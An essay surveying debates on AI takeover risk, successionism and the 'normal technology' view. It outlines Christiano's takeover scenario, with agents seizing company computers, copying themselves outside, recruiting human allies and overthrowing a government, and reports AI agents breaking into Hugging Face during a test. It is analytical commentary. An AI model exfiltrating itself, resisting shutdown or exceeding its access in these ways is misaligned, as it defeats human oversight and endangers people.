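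*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen. In this scenario, a company automates its research, and a large group of its own AI agents gains control of its computers, much as happened at OpenAI but with far more capable agents. The agents copy themselves to machines outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the systems that run on the internet, and then overthrow the American government.

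In lectures in Toronto a week before the interview, Christiano explained why the government might not be able to stop AIs. An AI could recruit human allies and exploit people's quarrels with one another. If the government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or a government or company was abusing it (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This part of the scenario requires no new science, and an AI could take control without robots because people would do the physical work for it.

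Christiano used to expect a slower process. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said the most likely way for people to die was for them to deploy "a lot of A.I. everywhere" and come to depend on it before the systems turned on them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off gradually and that people would make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that, apart from the timing, the picture is close to one Christiano might have drawn ten years ago.

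Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his date because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because of METR's finding at Anthropic. His date is therefore based partly on the same evidence as the other forecasts that changed in November, but his concern about what would happen after superintelligence arrived does not depend on METR's finding. He thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

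The figures are reasonably consistent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within the year, then a 10 percent risk of takeover implies that a superintelligence would have about a three in ten chance of taking over. He would put that chance higher if AI development went at full speed.

Christiano proposes stopping improvements to training algorithms until companies can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down because its models had become dangerous, a thief could continue the work. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and halt any research that could lead to superintelligence. Both proposals assume that governments or companies can still prevent the outcome, so even the gloomiest forecasters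 do not treat it as inevitable.

### What the estimates measure

Such estimates differ in the event they cover, the deadline and their assumptions, though people often compare them as if they were answers to the same question. Axios collected several of the figures in this table, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the last.

| Who | What would happen | By when | Chance |
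|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively | No date | Over 90% |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Carlsmith, in 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 | Over 10% |
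| Christiano | Takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover, if AI companies fail to act | Within three years | Nearly 50% |

Only Hubinger's figure is for human extinction within about ten years. Amodei's could include disasters that most people would survive. Hinton's estimates have varied. MIRI quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent. In a later interview cited by Fortune, he said nearly all experts could agree that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99. He added that he happened to agree with Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20 percent, according to Axios. The range from 1 to 99 percent probably describes what experts agree on rather than Hinton's own estimate.

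These numbers will be hard to check, like Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's 10 percent and a sceptic's 1 percent are equally likely to be the better estimate. After a year without a takeover, they should still give Christiano's figure a 48 percent chance of being the better one. His estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence is easier to test, and so are the smaller steps that would have to come first, such as agents that keep copies of themselves running outside a company after it has tried to shut them down.

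## AI as a successor that humanity should accept or become

Yudkowsky and Christiano want to prevent AI from replacing humanity. Other people think humanity should accept AI as its successor, or hope to become part of that successor themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that these ideas, which critics call successionism, have gradually gained momentum. *Alignment and succession* (2026), an essay opposing successionism, distinguishes the claim that AI should steer the future instead of people from the claim that a universe in which only AI had experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone can accept the second claim and still want people to go on running their own world.

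### Machines as descendants

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) described intelligent machines as humanity's children and expected them to equal people within forty years, by 2028. He argued that each generation inherits genes and also culture, by which he meant the knowledge stored in brains, libraries and computers. In his view, culture had so far needed people to carry it, but once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, it could pass from one machine to the next and would no longer need people. He described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but expected the machines to carry on what people had begun.

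In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) based the date on a comparison with the eye. The retina sends the brain about ten million results a second, and a computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. He took the whole brain to be about 10,000 times as powerful, which gives 10¹³ instructions a second. Restrepo's range is 100 to 100,000 times higher. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ in the early 2000s, sooner than Moravec expected, but nobody had software that could make one think like a person.

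### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

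The first step makes succession hard to prevent, but not inevitable, since countries have agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals without a world government. The fourth step holds between humans and chimpanzees but much less among humans, since the most intelligent people rarely rule. Sutton also doesn't claim that any of this will happen soon. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades.

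Sutton thinks people should be proud of this future. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

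But an event can be inevitable without being good. Patel accepted all four steps but objected that even kinship with our successors would not guarantee a good outcome, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks its present state is "pretty bad". Patel replied that Russians who were tired of the tsar in the early 1900s were open to change too, but would have been wise to ask what sort of revolution they would get. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to have it their way because they were here first.

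Sutton also wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody can stop succession, it will happen even to people who object. His contrast between copying and design doesn't fit today's AI either. Developers can copy a language model perfectly without understanding how it works, so by his description it is more like a living thing than a designed one.

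### Shiller's argument for replacement

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that people should bring about their own extinction. The argument of Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* can be set out like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human faults such as ageing and cruelty, so these minds could have much better lives than ours.
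3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would do more good supporting artificial lives than human ones.
4. If a comparatively small sacrifice by people alive today would make later generations much better off, they should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

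Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" but doesn't say that people have a duty to do it or that anyone should be barred from having children. In a footnote, he says it seems about as plausible to him that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth to end the suffering of wild animals. He invites readers who find his conclusion absurd to work out which premise they reject.

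Shiller bases the fourth premise on a puzzle about future people. If we keep burning coal, different couples will meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from the warmer climate would never have existed if we had stopped. We can't have made them worse off as long as their lives are worth living, but it still seems wrong to choose the worse future. Shiller concludes that we must care how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be. And if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, he sees no good reason why we may refuse to make it much better by making a small sacrifice.

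Some philosophers would reject this symmetry. Jan Narveson held in the 1970s that it is morally good to make people happy but morally neutral to create happy people. On that view, we wrong nobody by not creating wonderful artificial beings. But it also makes it hard to explain why burning the coal is wrong, and it gives us no reason to create future humans for the sake of their happiness either.

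### Would the successors matter?

Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious and argues for this only briefly. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could combine them into a being that acts as we do, and we would be under pressure to believe that it also feels as we do. This argument applies best to a close copy of a brain. A language model has a different structure and learned to talk about feelings from the writing of people who have them, so its statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any.

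Uncertainty about machine consciousness matters because people could not undo their own extinction. Suppose artificial lives would be ten times as good as ours if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing otherwise. A simple calculation of expected value then favours replacement whenever the chance of consciousness is above 10 percent, even if that leaves almost a 90 percent risk of a world in which nobody feels anything. Waiting a century to find out would be a very small loss by comparison if the successors could last for millions of years. Shiller calls this doubt very reasonable, but warns that people who rely on it alone would have no answer if science removed it.

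According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thinks some AI systems would be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI as a slave. If he is right, people would owe such systems decent treatment, but they would not be obliged to give up the planet to them, just as a newborn's full moral standing does not oblige its parents to die to make room for it.

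### Would their lives be better?

One objection to Shiller's second premise is that struggle and failure give human lives some of their value. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Even if medicine could remove our faults, he thinks that creating artificial beings from scratch would be easier and that humans would still need a great deal of food and land.

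These replies assume that developers can choose what the AIs they build are like. Developers currently can't do this reliably, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster. An AI that took over because its training had gone wrong would not be the wise and caring successor Shiller describes, so his argument gives no reason to welcome it. Successionists who think it wrong to align AI with human values face a similar problem, because they would give up the main way of making sure the successor is good.

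The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Shiller responds to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by allowing that we might keep a "token number" of them in small communities. But for a civilisation that had spread into space, eight billion people on one planet might count as a token number. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating artificial descendants could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. His argument does not depend on human extinction.

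### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller compares our attachment to our species to prejudice in favour of one's own sex or race. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2025 definition of AGI, thinks that some partiality is reasonable because it reflects real relationships. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests judging an outcome by

S = Σ c·w

Here w is how well each being's life is going, and c is how closely that being is connected to whoever is judging, through shared history, values and projects. A strict utilitarian sets c at 1 for everyone, while an egoist sets it at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks thinks the right view is between these two, so a parent may save their own child from a fire instead of two strangers, though the strangers' welfare still matters.

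Hendrycks imagines replacing a billion joyful humans with 100 trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human has a well-being of 100 and each AI has 1, the AIs have a thousand times as much in total. But Hendrycks's formula divides the credit for each piece of a culture among the beings that carry it, so it counts their average well-being rather than their total. The AIs would lower that average from 100 to about 1.

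This is a good answer to anyone who would fill the universe with barely contented machines, but a weaker one to Shiller, who imagines successors with better lives than ours. If each successor had a well-being of 200 and had learned our languages and history, the average would rise to about 200. Only the loss of what humans alone had carried, such as private memories, would then count against replacing us.

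The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought the only question left for a human would be which side to be on. *Alignment and succession* likewise argues that people may protect their own line of descent without first proving that it is the best possible. One reader replied that an AI could claim the same right and take over the universe. Another felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Loyalty to humanity is therefore a strong reason not to push living people aside, but a weaker reason to keep the distant future human.

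The essay also compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A person can reasonably refuse without being able to list everything good about a forest. A reader objected that a truly better forest would not be plastic, and described one with enormous climbable trees and no mosquitoes. That is fair, but people could try such a forest in one place and keep the others, whereas they could not go back to being human after the last human had died.

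### Joining the machines

Kurzweil hopes to avoid the choice between people and machines by merging the two. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow" technical progress. In his account, people keep up by enhancing themselves. Altman took a similar view in a 2017 blog post, quoted in The Nation (2026). He wrote that humanity could merge with AI or be its "biological bootloader" and fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces a post from October in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as approval of replacement, though Musk did not say whether people would go to the stars too.

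Merging requires technology that does not exist yet. Experimental brain implants read commands from the brain, which lets some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they do not make the brain more intelligent. Moravec thought that even a brain in a robot body would fall behind, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second while computer components switch billions of times, so he proposed moving the mind out of the brain. In his imagined operation, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the program can control a new body.

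In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. If the number of neurons scientists could map doubled every year, they would be able to map a human brain after about 19 years, and they would still have to turn the map into a working mind.

The uploaded mind would also have to be the same person as the original. In Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that if uploading worked, you could run the program twice and be in two places at once. Since selves can't be duplicated, Torres concludes that nobody could upload themselves. The example shows that two copies can't both be you, but it doesn't quite show that a single gradual transfer would kill you. Still, if a copy made during your lifetime isn't you, believers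 in uploading have to explain why destroying your brain would turn it into you.

Derek Parfit, whose work Hendrycks builds on, argued that what matters in personal identity comes in degrees. An upload could then preserve most of what you care about in survival, even if there were no yes-or-no answer to whether it was you. But what matters could also be lost gradually. Moravec expected uploaded people to exchange memories and skills until they remembered mostly other people's experiences. Merger might therefore work technically and still leave nobody whom the original patients would recognise as themselves.

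Time is the hardest requirement to meet. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Kurzweil's dates leave 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, but superintelligence before 2030 would leave hardly enough time to test an implant, let alone offer it to eight billion people. AI could speed up the research. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people in Silicon Valley want to build an aligned superintelligence first and have it make merger possible. But people would then have to control the superintelligence before they could merge with it, so merging can't be how they solve that problem.

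Some people would also refuse enhancement. Torres distinguishes those who want enhanced and ordinary humans to coexist from those who want enhanced humans to replace ordinary ones, and thinks coexistence would quickly fail because ordinary people would be useless and in the way. That seems too pessimistic, since enhanced people would have ordinary parents and friends. But ordinary people would depend on the goodwill of enhanced people, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear that everyone will come to depend on AI.

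### Who could decide for everyone?

Shiller writes about what we should do "as a species", but a species has no way of making a decision. Suppose 99 percent of people voluntarily stopped having children, and the remaining 1 percent had families large enough to double their numbers every 35 years. The population would return to eight billion in about 230 years. Voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to agree and their descendants to keep agreeing, so even a sound argument for it would not make it likely. A takeover or economic pressure could remove people much more easily, but Shiller's argument doesn't justify either.

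The public is also far from accepting an AI successor. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, in which 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. The majority could be wrong about what AI deserves, and these questions were not about succession itself. But Shiller rules out replacing people against their wishes, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary, so by their own standards succession lacks the consent it needs to begin.

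## The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will take decades to change society and that people can stay in control throughout. Most forecasts that AI will replace people assume instead that society changes soon after AI becomes capable enough. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool and that it is a mistake to treat it as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

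Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish steps in AI progress that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products and adapt to them, which is usually the slowest step. A hospital can get a new model on the day it comes out, but it still has to connect the model to its records, find out where the model fails and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

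Safety is one reason for the delay. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which supplied better data for the next version. But this took more than two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill someone.

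Organisations cause delays too. Much of what their employees know is not written down, so an AI may have to learn a job separately in each company, and privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling what it learns. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while much of a lawyer's work involves judgements with no single right answer.

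### What the comparison with electricity supports

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electricity saw little improvement in efficiency. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

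This is good evidence that a useful technology can be available for decades before most of its benefits arrive, but it doesn't show how many decades AI will need. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, whereas a dynamo could not help redesign the factory. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But AI can't accept legal liability or license itself to practise medicine, so the comparison works best where law or trust is the obstacle.

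The comparison is also weak evidence about whether people can control AI, because a dynamo has no aims of its own. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. A gradual start is compatible with both the view in *AI as Normal Technology* and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

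### Power and the work of checking

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they argue that AI working alone should be compared with people using AI.

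Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a person can hardly improve on the computer's choice of move. They believe trained people are already close to the best possible performance at many other tasks, because the outcome is partly random. They make the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

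The forecasting prediction is now in doubt. According to Alexander, AI had equalled or beaten the best human forecasters on standard questions by November 2026. But the prediction also covers teams of trained people using simple software, and a tie would be expected if both AI and people had reached the limit of what can be forecast. A large and lasting lead for AI would refute the prediction.

Persuasion is harder to test. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, the most people could lose by giving in was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that AI has beaten people at a game like Mafia, in which players deceive one another about which side they are on. That result has a similar weakness, because a player who believes a lie loses only the game.

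If people using AI can keep up with AI acting alone, controlling AI is mostly an engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend precautions that engineers already use. An AI system should have access only to what it needs, its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to have to approve every action, because the reviewer would soon approve everything without reading it, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

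They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) applies this to programming. People decide what to build, write the code, test it, connect it to customers' systems and take responsibility for it. He estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the work.

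Suppose a project takes nine months, three of them for writing code. If AI writes code ten times as fast and everything else stays the same, the project takes 6.3 months. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would still take six. Human decisions and review then limit how fast it can go. This may be one reason Anthropic's engineers could merge eight times as much code but, by the company's own account, did not become eight times as productive.

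Human checking is a bottleneck only as long as AI agents need it. Someone who reviews the work of ten agents today might supervise a thousand later, if the agents become more reliable. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting. But one crane operator does the work of many labourers, so people can keep control and still lose most of the jobs.

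Employment falls unless demand for the work grows as fast as each worker's output. Narayanan says that demand has grown even faster in software, where the number of jobs rose about ten-thousandfold while successive tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed about the same, although AI is good at parts of both jobs.

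In all these cases, the machines left some essential work to people. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. A company could pay people to let it record them at work, then train the next model on the recordings. That may be harder than it sounds, because recordings don't always show why an expert did something.

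### What would have to be true

For AI to remain a normal technology over the next ten years, four things have to hold:

1. The main obstacles to its use lie outside AI, and better AI does not quickly remove them.
2. In most important work, people using AI do at least as well as AI alone.
3. Companies and governments keep people in control, even where less supervision would be cheaper.
4. No AI gains power by a route that avoids ordinary adoption.

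So far, the figures for 2026 support the claim about obstacles. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results that Fortune reported in December. Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees had used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this difference between occasional and daily use. By early 2025, people were already pointing out that 40 percent of American adults had taken up generative AI within two years, while 20 percent had taken up personal computers within three. But computers were expensive, and the figure for AI included people who hardly used it.

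In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. That share had not risen even though models had improved greatly, which is good evidence that AI can become more capable without a matching increase in its economic effect. It is not evidence that the effect is small everywhere, because a company that saved a few thousand dollars counts the same as one that doubled its profit. Adoption also varies by industry, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI.

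Programming is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers adopted agents early. An October 2026 study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software. That fits Narayanan's view that writing code was never the main obstacle, though companies may also need time to learn how to use the extra code.

Narayanan's research group looked for an obstacle in the models themselves by testing those that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which included consistency and the ability to notice one's own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent answers in November suggest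 that this may be changing, but only on short, easy questions.

Whether people stay in control of AI depends partly on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Waymo, the most careful developer of self-driving cars, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped decide this competition. They admit that safety did not give social media companies the same advantage, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. Harm from many uses of AI in offices and governments will also be hard to prove.

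Even careful companies may keep only nominal control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. Narayanan told the Seoul audience that a world where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. His confident forecast that people will stay in charge is therefore partly a policy proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to reduce human supervision.

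### The route through the laboratory

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for others to adopt AI. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a company, with *AI as Normal Technology*, in which researchers depend on what they learn from real-world use.

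AI companies face few of the usual obstacles to adopting AI. Their staff build the tool, know the work it has to do and rarely need a regulator's permission to use it. Within six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it. After ChatGPT's release, it took about four years for a similar share of American businesses to use AI at all. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much faster adoption can be inside an AI company.

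Other companies show signs of this too. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, attributes its recent advances and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement (Faridi 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). In November OpenAI gave one of its models the company's first "High" rating for self-improvement. Way Into AI cautions that most of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves, although METR's estimate for Anthropic came from outsiders.

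Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) why they had barely discussed self-improvement. They thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the lab. He also said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like it causes a break with the past. This is a significant concession, even though he did not expect such a break.

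Narayanan was calm partly because "recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. It might mean only that a model suggests many small changes to its own training, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, or it might mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Companies rarely make clear in their announcements where their systems fall between these extremes. Narayanan also holds that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. For example, a self-improving AI might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients.

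That is a strong argument against the sudden replacement of doctors, but a much weaker one against a takeover, because an AI that breaks into computers does not have to wait for clinical trials or customers. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any customer having to adopt them first.

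This is the clearest case in which events have made the argument out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the test needed the ordinary precautions they recommend, such as strict limits on access. But those precautions have to be in place inside the laboratory before anyone deploys the system, so the speed of development matters more than they allowed. Narayanan continued to defend the framework after the break-ins, including in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show.

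### A quarrel about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes are less about AI than about how technology changes over time. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technology develops in the long run.

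Their oldest example is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he took the rate at which coal extraction doubled as a sign of a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Kurzweil's version is harder to refute. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off but expects a new one to take over every time, so more data about the latest technology won't settle whether he or a sceptic who expects a limit is right.

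Fisher and Severini think the heaviest burden of proof falls on people who call the transformation inevitable. They also warn that this belief can help bring the transformation about, because companies and governments that expect it compete to achieve it first. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also choosing a historical precedent when they compare AI with electricity, and they need to justify their choice as much as Kurzweil needs to justify his.

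Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They call their view a worldview, and say that it seems almost tautological to those who share it and that if it is wrong, it is probably wrong "wholesale". They also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because they predict slow effects however fast AI improves. That is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption and control can count against their view, such as rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

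Part of the disagreement has become more empirical since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, when hardly anyone could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR and the companies have since tried, and better measurements could settle that question. Predicting how faster AI research would affect the rest of society is still largely a matter of judgement about history.

### A sceptical case that aged quickly

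In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi makes a bolder claim than Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, or any of its necessary precursors, in the sixty years since Good's article. He says that no AI has kept improving itself, that people have made every major advance in AI design, and that no system has shown dangerous aims of its own.

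The sixty years are weaker evidence than they seem, because Good's argument is about what happens once a machine is better than people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in that time. El Louadi's main chart shows AI improving along a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth of training compute, using a standard formula that converts more compute into better predictions. The line would have been smooth however much the models had contributed to their own development.

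Thorstad also shows spending on AI research rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. His figures on drugs and computer chips are much better evidence that progress gets more expensive.

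Within a year, several of El Louadi's factual claims were out of date. He called current models "narrow", but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a series of other results, some of them by a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system from a laptop. He listed misalignment as a speculative risk that nobody had observed, but the break-ins and the UK AI Security Institute's test have since provided examples, though none was close to lethal. His statement that AI had not helped speed up its own development no longer fits METR's findings.

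His strictest claim still stands, because nobody has shown an AI that keeps improving itself without people, and METR did not find one at Anthropic. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a similar division of labour.

El Louadi thinks talk of extinction mainly serves to distract people from the power of a few large companies. That concentration of power is a serious problem, but a company's reasons for publicising a danger don't show whether the danger is real. He wants governments to focus on harms that people can already observe, but his first example is job losses, and he cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk". That number is a forecast, and it describes the kind of rapid replacement that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.
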